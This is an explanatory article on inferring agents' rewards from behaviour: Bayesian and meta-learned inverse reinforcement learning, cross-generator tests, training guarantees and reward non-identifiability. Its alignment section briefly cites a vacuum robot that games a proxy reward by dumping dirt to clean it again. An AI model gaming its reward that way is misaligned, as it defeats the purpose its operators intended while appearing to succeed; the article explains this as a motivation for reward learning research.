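# Meta-learning to infer rewards from generated goals and artificial agents

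## Inferring what an agent wants, and training a network to do it

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. Classical IRL algorithms analyse one agent at a time and rely on a hand-written model of how agents make decisions. A newer approach uses a neural network. Researchers write a program that generates artificial agents with many different goals, then train the network on the behaviour of thousands of these agents to infer the goals of agents outside its training data. Researchers do not yet know whether such a network learns a skill that transfers to unfamiliar agents or only absorbs the program's assumptions.

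Suppose an agent is in a room divided into squares, with some walls and four coloured objects. It walks past a nearby green object and takes a long route to an orange one. The same agent is then placed in a different room, where the walls and objects have moved. Most people would predict with some confidence that it will go to the orange object again, because it walked further to get it the first time. If it had taken the nearby green object instead, the prediction would be less clear, because the agent might like green or might just dislike walking. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained a network to predict where agents would go in rooms of this kind, and it made the same distinction from a single walk.

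### Rewards, policies and demonstrations

The usual formal description of the room is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states (here, where the agent and the objects are), a set of actions (up, down, left, right, stay), and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones. The reward function assigns a number to each state or action and so defines what the agent is trying to achieve. Rabinowitz and colleagues treat the reward function as part of the agent rather than the room, so two agents in the same room can have different goals.

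A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or a probability for each action, in every state. A demonstration is a recorded run of states and actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for the policy that maximises total discounted reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers the reward function from demonstrations. Ng and Russell (2000) gave early algorithms for IRL in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and noted that many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

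Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue for learning an agent's reward instead of copying its policy, because they consider the reward the most transferable description of a task. If the walls move, a copied route (left, left, up) is useless, but an observer who knows that the agent wants the orange object can work out a new route.

### Weighing goals by probability

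Since several goals usually fit what the agent did, Ramachandran and Amir proposed to compute a probability for each. The rule is Bayes' theorem: the posterior (the probability of a reward function after seeing the behaviour) is proportional to the prior (its probability beforehand) times the likelihood of the actions given that reward. In the form that Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, still use as the standard one, it reads

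$$P(R \mid D) \;\propto\; P(R)\prod_{(s,a)\in D}\frac{e^{\beta Q^*_R(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q^*_R(s,a')}}$$

where $D$ is the set of observed state–action pairs and $Q^*_R(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally from then on. The fraction is the behaviour model, the assumed rule that turns a reward function into actions. It describes a noisy planner, which picks better actions more often but not always. The number β sets how reliable the planner is: near zero it acts at random, and at high values it almost never errs. Multiplying the fractions together is legitimate only if the agent follows one fixed policy throughout. Ramachandran and Amir assume that, and they also assume that the agent is pursuing its reward and not exploring.

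A worked example in the room shows how much the inference depends on these assumptions. Suppose that every agent values orange at 1 and green at 0, and that green is two steps away and orange eight. Four agents in five lose 0.01 per step, and the fifth, a reluctant walker, loses 0.5 (Rabinowitz and colleagues used these penalties and this proportion). Suppose also that there is no discounting, that the agent makes a single choice for the whole walk, and that β, which sets how reliably agents act on their preferences, is 1. Fetching orange is then worth 0.92 to an ordinary agent and −3 to a reluctant walker, while green is worth −0.02 and −1. If the agent fetches orange, the probability that it is a reluctant walker falls from 20% to 4%. If it takes green, the probability rises to 44%. With β = 2, the same green choice raises it to 65%.

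The prior also has to be chosen. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior when nothing is known, a Gaussian or Laplacian prior when most states probably carry little reward, and a prior with peaks at both extremes for planning problems in which only a few goal states matter.

Computing the posterior exactly takes a lot of computation, because each candidate reward function needs its own $Q^*_R$, which means solving a new planning problem. The posterior also has a known formula only in a few special cases. Ramachandran and Amir approximated it with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk that visits candidate reward functions roughly in proportion to their posterior probability. Bajgar and colleagues avoid the repeated planning by estimating the Q-values first and deducing the reward from them, and they report the first Bayesian IRL from raw pixels. Their method still has to fit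 its model again for each expert.

### Paying for the inference in advance

Amortised inference trains a network in advance to compute an approximate posterior directly, which avoids a fresh calculation for each case. *BayesFlow 2* (Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a software library for the method, describes the training procedure. A simulator repeatedly draws a hidden quantity from the prior and generates the data that it would produce. The network then learns to put high probability on the hidden quantity behind each simulated data set. In IRL, the hidden quantity is the reward function and the data are demonstrations. After training, one pass through the network replaces the random walk. No planner runs during that pass, so the network must have learned any information about planning that it needs from the simulations.

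Machine-learning researchers more often call this meta-learning, which means training on many related tasks so that the learner can pick up a new one from little data. In meta-IRL, each task is to infer one agent's reward from a few demonstrations. *Generalize and Guide* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) sorts the methods into two families. Context-based methods compress the demonstrations into a short code and feed it to a reward network that all tasks share. Gradient-based methods learn a starting point for the reward network that needs only a small correction on the new demonstrations. Some related systems fit neither family. The network of Rabinowitz and colleagues predicts the agent's next actions without having to output a reward. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains on behaviour paired with its known reward, as one would train an image classifier on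 labelled pictures. Here, "observer" means any trained network that predicts an agent's goal or actions from its behaviour.

Liu and Zhang object that meta-IRL typically needs access to all the training environments as well as the demonstrations, and that this is often impractical in robotics. For example, someone may have recordings of robots cleaning many homes but be unable to rebuild the homes. Simulation avoids this problem because the program that makes the demonstrations also makes the environments. Such a program, called a generator, has three parts: one that samples environments, such as room layouts; one that samples reward functions, such as how much an agent values each object; and a behaviour model, which may be perfect planning, noisy planning or something stranger. Schwarzer and colleagues simulated one robot hand that at each moment might lunge towards a random spot, and another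 that reached for a systematically wrong place, at the extreme the mirror image of its goal.

Nearly all of this work assumes that the new agent comes from the same generator as the training agents. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this assumption standard in meta-learning. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2025), which deals with very large populations of interacting agents, also makes it. The learner there is not told the distribution of tasks, but the test task still comes from that distribution. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that their method approaches the best possible inference as data grow, provided the training pairs come from the true distribution. Good performance on new agents from the observer's own generator is therefore roughly what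 one should expect, and it does not show what the observer has learned.

### Skill, fitted prior or shortcut

Finding out requires a cross-generator test, an evaluation on data from a generator whose environments, rewards or behaviour model differ from those used in training. A raw score on such a test means little, since the new agents' goals may be harder to infer. A useful comparison is the mismatched Bayesian baseline, the score that exact Bayesian inference gets on the new data using the training generator's prior.

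Rabinowitz and colleagues plotted this baseline for agents much simpler than the walkers above. Each agent picks among five moves with fixed probabilities, and a number α sets how lopsided those probabilities tend to be across the population. At α = 0.01 nearly every agent has one favourite move, and at α = 3 most agents spread their choices over several moves. After one observed move, exact inference gives a probability of (1 + α)/(1 + 5α) that the agent repeats it, which is 96% at α = 0.01 and 25% at α = 3. The mismatched baseline is an observer that applies the 96% rule to agents from the α = 3 population, so it calculates correctly from the wrong prior.

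Three hypotheses about what training produces then lead to different results:

- A transferable skill beats the baseline. The observer notices from the demonstrations that this agent is unlike the training agents, and adjusts in a way that the training prior does not allow.
- A fitted prior equals it. The observer has learned to do Bayesian inference under the generator's assumptions, and it repeats those assumptions wherever it goes.
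- A shortcut falls below it. The observer has found some regularity that gives the right answer inside the generator without any inference about goals. If every training agent reaches its preferred object, for instance, the last square of the walk is all one needs to look at, until an agent turns up that someone interrupted halfway.

The distinction between a fitted prior and a shortcut has a basis in statistics. Kühmichel and colleagues point out that a converged MCMC sampler returns the posterior of the assumed model, however badly that model fits reality. An amortised network has no such guarantee. When real data differ from the simulations, its output can drift from that posterior and reflect the training data and the network's biases instead. Its stated uncertainty may then no longer correspond to any coherent Bayesian update.

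However, a network can beat the baseline without having learned anything. Suppose it gives each of the five moves a probability of 20%. On the mixed population, after one observed move, its average log score (the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the agent's next move, where zero is perfect) is −1.61. The mismatched baseline scores −3.50, and the best attainable score is −1.60. If beating the baseline were enough, this network would count as having a transferable skill. Yet it also scores −1.61 on the lopsided population, where exact inference reaches −0.21. A win on foreign agents should therefore count only if the observer first comes close to exact inference on its own generator. Computing the baseline is also feasible for small grids but seldom for anything larger, so in richer settings the evidence for or against the three hypotheses is mostly indirect.

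### New rewards, new environments, new behaviour

A test can change any of the generator's three parts. *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a survey of amortised methods in the sciences, makes a similar distinction between a simulator with the wrong mechanism, a prior that puts little weight near the truth, and observations unlike any in the simulations. In IRL, the three changes affect the formula above in quite different ways.

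New rewards make the prior inaccurate, because the agents want something that training agents rarely or never wanted, such as two objects in a fixed order. Further demonstrations will usually correct the error as long as the prior gave that goal some weight, but no number of them will correct it if the weight was zero.

Exact Bayesian inference can adapt to a new environment because it takes the new layout as given and plans in it from scratch. If only the rooms have changed, and the observer can see them in full, this baseline is no longer mismatched and no observer can beat it on average. Matching it would still be an achievement for a network, which has no planner. Liu and Zhang's example of a robot that must pick up mugs of unfamiliar shapes and placements is a change of environment, while giving the robot a different job would be a change of reward.

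A new behaviour model is the most dangerous of the changes because it makes the likelihood wrong. If a hand reaches for the mirror image of its goal, an observer that expects competent reaching will infer the wrong goal, and each further demonstration will make it more certain. The survey concludes that diagnostics help, but no method fully resolves the case of a structurally wrong simulator.

Success on one of these changes is therefore weak evidence of success on the others. An observer that copes with new walls can relate a path to a layout, but it may still fail when an agent gestures at what it wants instead of going to get it.

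### Why it matters for alignment

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people actually want. Designers who write a reward function in advance usually end up with a proxy, and proxies can fail badly. For example, a vacuum robot rewarded for each act of cleaning up dirt does best by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. Bajgar and colleagues start from Stuart Russell's proposal that a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, should begin uncertain about what they are, and should treat human behaviour as evidence about them. Assistance games, in which a machine helps a person whose goal it does not know, formalise this proposal. Such an assistant might cope with change better than one trained on a fixed proxy, since it can revise its idea of the goal as it watches the person, but only if its inference still works after the change. If it infers goals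 using only a prior fitted to simulated people, it still relies on the designers' fixed assumptions, which are now in the generator of those people instead of the reward function.

Inferring a goal is also different from adopting it. Rabinowitz and colleagues say explicitly that their observer is meant to predict agents, not imitate them. Learning that an agent wants the orange object doesn't make the observer pursue it. An assistant needs a further objective that makes it adopt the person's inferred goal, and prediction scores don't measure whether it has that objective. Ramachandran and Amir list, as one use of reward learning, a poker program that infers what its human opponent values, including a fondness for certain hands, to play better against them.

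## What training on a generator converges to in theory

If a network is flexible enough, sees enough agents and reaches the lowest possible loss, it will in theory compute the exact Bayesian answer under the generator's assumptions, including its prior. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) derives this result for sequences of any kind, so it applies directly to sequences of actions.

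### From log loss to Bayes' theorem

Let θ stand for everything that distinguishes one agent from another, meaning its reward function and any quirks in how it acts. The generator draws θ from a prior P(θ) and runs the agent in a room. The observer never receives θ. Before each action, it receives the history h of what the agent has done so far and assigns a probability π(x | h) to every possible next action x. Its log loss is −ln π(x | h), where x is the action the agent takes.

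Now take one history, such as walking past the green object, and collect all the training agents that produced it. The share of agents of type θ in this group is P(θ | h), because that is what the posterior means. The next actions in the group therefore have the frequencies

$$P(x \mid h) = \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid h)\,P(x \mid \theta, h),$$

which statisticians call the posterior predictive distribution. Nobody has to apply Bayes' theorem to get it, since the sampling has already sorted the agents by history. Averaged over all histories, the observer's loss is

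$$L(\pi) = \sum_h P(h)\Big[H\big(P(\cdot \mid h)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid h)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid h)\big)\Big].$$

The entropy H is the unpredictability that remains for even the best observer, and training cannot change it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the observer's probabilities are from the true frequencies, and it reaches its minimum of zero only when the two are equal. The loss is therefore lowest when π(x | h) equals P(x | h) for every history that the generator can produce. By the same reasoning, if the observer instead predicts the reward function, which the researchers supply as a label, the loss is lowest when its prediction equals the posterior over reward functions.

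Ortega and colleagues call it a very strong assumption that training finds this minimum. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested this on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits (slot-machine problems in which the player has to find out which arm pays better), all with known optimal solutions. Small recurrent networks trained on 20-step episodes gave outputs almost indistinguishable from the optimal ones. The internal computation was similar too. Mikulik and colleagues compared the networks' memory states with those of the optimal solutions, which for a coin of unknown bias need to hold only the number of heads and tails. They fitted a translation between the two in both directions, and the translated states gave nearly the same outputs. However, these tasks need very little memory, and none of them involves watching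 someone else plan.

Results are more mixed for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. In experiments in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025), the gap between a transformer's answer and the exact one generally shrank with more training prompts and with longer ones. *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces* (2026) proves that, for one constructed family of tasks, an architecture with a running memory achieves strictly lower error than a transformer, but the proof models the transformer as a memoryless learner that only fits the examples in its prompt.

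### A correct calculation from the wrong prior

Suppose a room has a green object near the agent and an orange one further away. Half of all agents prefer green and half prefer orange. In each group, a fraction q of agents always take the nearest object, and the rest take the one they prefer. The observer sees an agent take the green object and has to judge whether it prefers green.

Every agent that prefers green takes it, which accounts for half the population. Agents that prefer orange take green only if they are nearest-takers, which accounts for another q/2. So

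$$P(\text{prefers green} \mid \text{took green}) = \frac{1/2}{1/2 + q/2} = \frac{1}{1+q}.$$

This is 0.83 at q = 0.2, 0.56 at q = 0.8, and 1 at q = 0. An ideal observer trained at q = 0.2 will therefore answer 0.83, and it will go on answering 0.83 in a population where q is 0.8. Its extra log loss on each such case is

$$\tfrac{5}{9}\ln\frac{5/9}{5/6} + \tfrac{4}{9}\ln\frac{4/9}{1/6} \approx 0.21 \text{ nats}$$

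The observer's total loss is 0.90 nats (a nat is the unit of log loss when the logarithm is natural), exactly the same as the mismatched Bayesian baseline's. This is worse than the 0.69 nats for someone who ignores the walk and gives each object 50%.

Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, found the same behaviour in trained transformers. The networks had to predict the output of a linear function with five unknown coefficients, and a prompt could include a hint about the coefficients, which was sometimes irrelevant. Before seeing any examples, the best predictor multiplies the hint by the probability that it is relevant. Networks trained with 90% of hints relevant gave them a weight of about 0.88. They used the same weight when every test hint was relevant, so they got only 60% of the hint's attainable value, measured by the number of examples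 it could replace. The opposite change, from fully reliable hints in training to 90% reliable hints in testing, reduced performance only slightly.

That last result depends on the scoring rule. Nguyen and colleagues used squared error, which limits the penalty for overconfidence. An observer trained at q = 0 is certain that the agent prefers green, so under log loss, a single agent that doesn't would give it an infinite loss.

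A well-chosen second demonstration can correct the inference. For example, the same agent could be placed in a room where orange is near and green is far. If it takes green again, it prefers green. If it takes orange, it must be a nearest-taker, so its walks give no evidence of its preference and the probability returns to 50%. Both conclusions hold for any q between 0 and 1, so an observer trained at the wrong q does as well as one trained at the right one.

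### What a mixture of generators guarantees

Designers can also vary the doubtful assumption during training. Suppose the program first picks one of several generators, the i-th with probability $w_i$, and then draws a whole sequence of behaviour from it. The ideal observer's probability for a complete sequence x is the weighted sum of the probabilities under each generator. No term in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms. If P\* is the generator that really produced the sequence and w is its weight, then

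$$P(x) = \sum_i w_i P_i(x) \;\ge\; w\,P^*(x), \qquad\text{so}\qquad -\ln P(x) \;\le\; -\ln P^*(x) + \ln\frac{1}{w}.$$

The probability of a sequence is the product of the observer's successive predictions, so −ln P(x) is the observer's total log loss. The observer therefore loses at most ln(1/w) more than one that knew the true generator from the start, however long the sequence. Ortega and colleagues give the same bound per step (their printed version is missing a minus sign).

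For instance, suppose half the training sequences contain agents from a q = 0.2 population and half from a q = 0.8 population, with each agent's true preference revealed before the next one arrives. The observer's expected total extra loss is at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, over any number of agents. An observer trained only at 0.2 and tested at 0.8 has an average extra loss of 0.19 nats per agent, which adds up to more than 0.69 nats by the fourth agent. If each sequence holds a single agent, the observer trained on both populations cannot infer which one the agent comes from, so it answers as if q were 0.5. Its extra loss when a q = 0.8 agent takes the near object is still only 0.03 nats, compared with 0.21 for the observer trained only at 0.2.

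The guarantee is much weaker when data are scarce. For a generator with a weight of one in a thousand, the total excess log loss can reach 6.9 nats. That is negligible over a thousand actions, but an assistant that has to infer a goal from two or three demonstrations could be badly wrong and still be within the bound.

Networks also reach the minimum only approximately, and this matters most for rare agents. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider a network whose total loss exceeds the ideal by at most η bits on average over the training distribution. On a task with weight w, they show, its loss exceeds that of an observer that knew the task by at most about

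$$1.6\left(\log_2\frac{1}{w} + \frac{\eta}{w}\right) \text{ bits.}$$

With η = 0.01 and w = 1/1,000, both terms inside the brackets are about 10 bits. With w = 1/1,000,000, the logarithm is only 20 bits, but η/w is 10,000. Training weights each error by how often it occurs, so a network can fail completely on agents that almost never appear in training while its average score barely changes.

Li and Teng also prove that the η/w term is unavoidable in the worst case. They take an ideal predictor and replace its predictions after one rare history with coin tosses, which hardly affects the average but ruins the task that always produces that history. This proves that such networks can exist, not that training tends to find them. (Li and Teng drafted their proofs with AI tools and state that they checked them all.)

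Their result for changed populations is more encouraging. If no type of agent is more than C times as common in testing as in training, the extra loss grows only in proportion to log C + Cη. Raising q from 0.2 in training to 0.8 in testing makes nearest-takers four times as common, so C is 4. If q rises from 0, no finite C exists.

### Outside the support

The training loss weights each history h by its probability P(h) under the generator. If the generator never produces a history, that weight is zero, so the observer's output after that history does not affect the loss.

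In the two rooms, with q = 0 in training, every agent takes the object it prefers, so no training agent takes green when green is near and then orange when orange is near. Exact inference gives no answer for such an agent, because Bayes' theorem divides zero by zero, and the mismatched baseline has no score either. One network might predict orange from the latest walk, another might predict green from the earlier one, and a third might give an intermediate prediction. All three could have a perfect training loss. Their predictions for this agent depend on the architecture, the initial weights and the details of the optimiser.

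Models are often given sequences longer than any they saw in training. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained several architectures on symbol sequences from random Markov sources, in which the next symbol depends on a varying number of previous ones. At the training length of 256 symbols, large transformers and large LSTMs (a kind of recurrent network) both matched the exact Bayesian predictor, so the training loss could not have distinguished them. At 1,024 symbols, the transformers failed and the LSTMs did best.

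In practice the support is smaller than in theory. If one training agent in a million is a nearest-taker, exact inference handles the two rooms correctly, but a sample of 100,000 training agents probably contains no nearest-takers for a network to learn from. Li and Teng note that a network may also give zero probability to a possible event that is absent from its training sample, and its expected KL loss can then be infinite however large the sample.

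A noisy behaviour model avoids zero probabilities, but if the model is wrong, more demonstrations can strengthen the error, as with the hand that reaches for the mirror image of its goal. Suppose that every training agent goes for its preferred object but slips 5% of the time, so no walk is impossible. The test agent instead always takes the nearer object, which is green in three rooms out of four and orange in the other. Exact inference treats the one orange choice as a slip and gives a 99.7% probability that the agent prefers green. The correct probability is 50%, because the agent's choices depend only on distance.

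Ideal training also doesn't provide a warning that something is unfamiliar. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes agents trained this way as ambiguity-neutral, meaning that they act in new situations as if the uncertainty were known. People tend to avoid such situations. The paper reports that modified training procedures made agents sensitive to ambiguity in simple decision experiments. An assistant that should ask for help when a user is unfamiliar may therefore need a training objective other than plain expected loss.

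### Making the generator broad enough

If guarantees hold only for what the generator can produce, one response is to make the generator broad enough to cover the real world. The best evidence that this can work comes from prior-data fitted networks (PFNs), which apply amortised inference to whole data sets. A PFN learns to predict held-out entries in synthetic data sets, and researchers then use it on real data without further training. *Position* (2025), which advocates the approach, explains that minimising the loss again leads towards the posterior predictive distribution, with data sets in place of agents.

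The leading example is TabPFN, which predicts one column of a table from the others. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) trained it on about 100 million synthetic tables. For each table, a program draws a random causal graph and sends random noise through it. The graph's links transform the noise with small neural networks, decision trees or rounding into categories. The program then picks some nodes as columns and another as the target, and adds distortions and missing values to make the table look more like real data.

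Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 57 real data sets with up to 10,000 rows. They rescaled scores on each data set so that the best method got 1 and the worst 0. With default settings, TabPFN averaged 0.939 on classification, and CatBoost, the strongest conventional method, averaged 0.752. With both tuned, the averages were 0.952 and 0.822. CatBoost won on some data sets, and *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* reports, as its title indicates, no advantage in medicine. But TabPFN was trained on synthetic tables, so its performance on real ones is strong evidence that synthetic training can carry over to real data.

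It is less clear which of the three hypotheses the result supports. Nobody can compute exact inference under TabPFN's prior, so the network can't be compared with that mismatched baseline. TabPFN may have succeeded because it learned a transferable skill, or because its prior is broad enough to give real tables reasonable weight. By the mixture bound, the second explanation is sufficient. Still, *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) finds that a PFN's implicit prior can systematically distort estimates of cause and effect when it differs from the real process.

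Grau-Moya and colleagues tried the broadest generator that theory offers. Solomonoff induction is an ideal method that considers every computer program that could have produced a sequence and gives a program of length ℓ bits the prior weight 2^−ℓ. Every computable pattern has some weight, so no computable agent lies outside the support. The method can't be computed, so they approximated it by generating random programs in a minimal programming language, running each for up to 1,000 steps and training networks to predict the outputs. Larger networks predicted better. Transformers trained on this data also showed a small gain in accuracy on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, that they had not trained on.

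*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) develops the same idea into an account of why large language models can adapt to so many tasks. The 2024 experiments support it only modestly. Grau-Moya and colleagues call the assumptions behind their convergence argument unrealistic, and they point out that random programs need not give much weight to the tasks people care about. If the shortest program for an agent is K bits long, its weight is roughly 2^−K, so Li and Teng's bound on the error from imperfect training can grow like η·2^K. For an agent that takes 100 bits to describe, 2^K is about 10^30. Even a prior that includes every agent can therefore leave a real network with no useful guarantee for nearly all of them.

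For reward inference, a more practical lesson is to include the unusual agents that matter in the training data. Li and Teng show that if designers give a family of tasks a share λ of the training data, the guarantee for that family depends on λ rather than on how rare the family was before. At a share of 5%, the penalty is of the order of 4.3 bits plus 20η. Designers could do this with impulsive, forgetful or misinformed agents, provided they can think of such agents and specify them.

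### Where the analogy with rewards breaks down

The comparison with tables works well for predicting actions. When an observer watches one person for a long time, each action shows whether the last prediction was right. TabPFN also had true examples of what it had to predict, because in the tests by Hollmann and colleagues it received 90% of each real table with the target column filled in.

An observer that infers rewards usually has no such examples, because it sees what a new person does but isn't told what the person wanted. A nearest-taker's preference never affects its choices, so the observer can't learn it by watching more rooms, and the observer's estimate stays where the generator set it. Suppose nine in ten nearest-takers in the training program preferred green. An ideal observer would recognise a nearest-taker after two rooms and predict every later walk correctly, but after a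 thousand rooms it would still put the probability that the nearest-taker prefers green at 90%.

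## What behaviour cannot reveal about rewards

The nearest-taker is an extreme case, because its preference has no effect on what it does. But the behaviour of competent agents also leaves their rewards partly undetermined, however long anyone watches them. Statisticians call a quantity partially identifiable when unlimited data would narrow it to a set of candidates but not to a single one. The set depends on the behaviour and on what the observer may assume about it, so a better architecture or more training cannot shrink the set.

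### Different rewards, identical behaviour

A corridor has three squares, A, B and C, with an orange object in C, where the walk ends. One agent gets a reward of 1 for entering C and nothing for anything else, and its discount factor is 0.9. A second agent gets no reward for reaching the object but gets a small penalty for doing anything except walking towards it: 0.09 for waiting in A, 0.1 for waiting in B and 0.19 for turning back from B to A. Both agents walk straight to C. If they are noisy planners, they also make the same mistakes equally often.

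The second reward function comes from the first by potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, with zero for states where the walk ends, and set

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where s′ is the state that the action leads to. In the corridor, Φ is 0.9 in A, 1 in B and 0 in C. Along any walk the added terms cancel, because each step adds the discounted potential of the square it enters and the next step subtracts it again. All that remains is −Φ of the starting square, which is the same for every walk from there. Each $Q^*(s,a)$ therefore falls by Φ(s), whatever the action. A noisy planner's choices depend only on the differences between actions, so they do not change.

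*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much ambiguity about the reward remains with unlimited data of various kinds. For a noisy planner with a known β, almost all the remaining ambiguity is potential shaping. The only other ambiguity occurs when an action has several possible outcomes, because the rewards for those outcomes can change as long as the action's average reward stays the same. The same result holds for maximum causal entropy agents, another common noisy model, in which the agent also gets a bonus for keeping its actions unpredictable.

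A perfect planner leaves more ambiguity about rewards because its behaviour shows which action is best but not by how much. The penalties in the corridor could be a hundred times larger without changing what it does. Formally, one can assign any value Ψ(s) to every state and then choose any rewards for which the optimal actions achieve that value and all other actions fall short. A noisy planner reveals more because it makes mistakes less often when they lose more reward.

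This ambiguity is harmless for planning in the same corridor, since the same walk is best under all the candidates, but it can do a lot of harm in a new environment. Suppose a builder adds a door from A straight to C. No earlier walk could have gone that way, so a reward function that subtracts 5 for using the door fits all the data, and an agent that plans with it will never use the door. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the new environment's transitions differ from the old ones, the learned reward can have any average value. The proof relies on reward functions that can depend on the state an action leads to, as the ones in the corridor do.

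### An agent that is bad at getting what it wants

So far the observer has known how the agent plans. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe an agent as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner that maps any reward function to a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill and biases. The observer knows the complete policy and has to infer the pair from it.

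Any reward function can be made to fit any policy, because one can always define a planner that returns that policy whatever reward function it receives. A less artificial example is an agent that walks to the orange object. It may like orange and plan well, or it may hate orange and always do what is worst by its own standards. In symbols, if a planner p and a reward function R produce a policy, so do −p and −R, where −p is the planner that treats every reward function as its negative. If p is a perfect planner, the first agent maximises R and the second minimises −R, which is equivalent. An assistant would bring the orange object closer if it accepted the first description, but hide it if it accepted the second. Watching the agent in more rooms does not help, because both descriptions predict the same behaviour in every room.

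The problem also arises with agents that are not perverse. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house and must call Bob's bet or fold. Bob can win only with four tens. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants the money and thinks four tens are unlikely. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judges from his confident play that he has them. Alice acts sensibly in both cases, but her beliefs about Bob's cards differ, and one reward function is the negative of the other for this hand. In practice one would watch her in other situations, such as a hand where she knew Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people who interpret each other this way already assume a lot about how people think.

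### Does simplicity break the tie?

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations does not rule out the perverse planner, however complicated it may seem. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) takes two minus signs, so the pairs are about equally simple.

Some degenerate pairs of planner and reward function also fit the behaviour without usefully explaining it. In one, the reward is zero everywhere and the planner always returns the observed policy. In another, the planner takes the action with the largest immediate reward, and the reward function gives 1 for the action the agent actually takes and 0 for any other. Any pair that explains the policy contains enough information to reproduce it, so a few more lines of code are enough to produce either degenerate pair.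 Both are therefore at most a few lines longer than the shortest possible explanation.

How much this proves depends on what "about equally simple" means. A simplicity prior usually halves an explanation's weight for each extra bit, so a ten-bit advantage gives odds of about 1,000 to 1. The formal result shows only that the gap is below some constant, which depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that one could rig a language so that the sensible pair is shortest. A language with a built-in command for finding a maximum but none for finding a minimum would tend to favour agents that pursue their rewards. Simplicity could then break the tie, but only because of an assumption built into the language, which the agent's behaviour does nothing to support.

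Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account of a person is much longer than the degenerate ones, because it would need so much detail. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also cite disagreements about what counts as rational, both between cultures and within one person over time. The conjecture is plausible for people but less so for a simulated agent whose planner is a few lines of code, though even then the sign of the agent's reward remains undetermined.

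An assistant that makes no assumptions about the planner could do badly in practice. Whatever policy it adopts, some reward function consistent with everything it has seen would make that policy at least half as bad as the worst possible case. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about which rewards are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. Observation alone cannot supply these beliefs. People evidently share some of them, since they often agree about what others want and where others go wrong.

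### When the behaviour model is wrong

Most researchers respond by choosing a behaviour model and accepting that it is only approximately right. Skalse and Abate study how much the approximation matters in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024).

Some errors in an observer's assumptions about an agent are harmless. If the observer assumes β is 1 when it is really 2, the inferred rewards come out at twice their true size, because a noisy planner's choices depend only on β multiplied by the Q-values. Doubling every reward does not change which policy is best. A wrong discount factor can be more serious. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.8 values an orange object at 2 and a green one at 1. The orange object is eight steps away and the green one is two. After discounting,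 orange is worth 0.34 and green 0.64, so the agent takes green. An observer that assumes perfect planning with a discount factor of 0.99 will conclude that orange is worth at most 6% more than green, when it is really worth twice as much.

Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that small, adversarially chosen biases in the model of the human can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. Rare actions are one way this can happen. Suppose a noisy planner with β = 1 chooses between two actions. If it picks the worse one once in 1,000 choices, the actions' values must differ by ln 999, or about 6.9. For a planner that does so once in a million choices, they must differ by about 13.8. The two planners behave almost identically, but the inferred difference is twice as large for the second, and it grows without limit as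 the mistake becomes rarer.

Hong and Bhatia also give conditions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model, and they consider this the more important result. In the two-action example, the condition holds if the agent picks each action at least 5% of the time. An error of one percentage point in its choice probabilities then shifts the inferred difference in reward by at most about 0.2. Better models of people are therefore worth having even if they are never perfect, as long as the inference does not depend on actions people almost never take.

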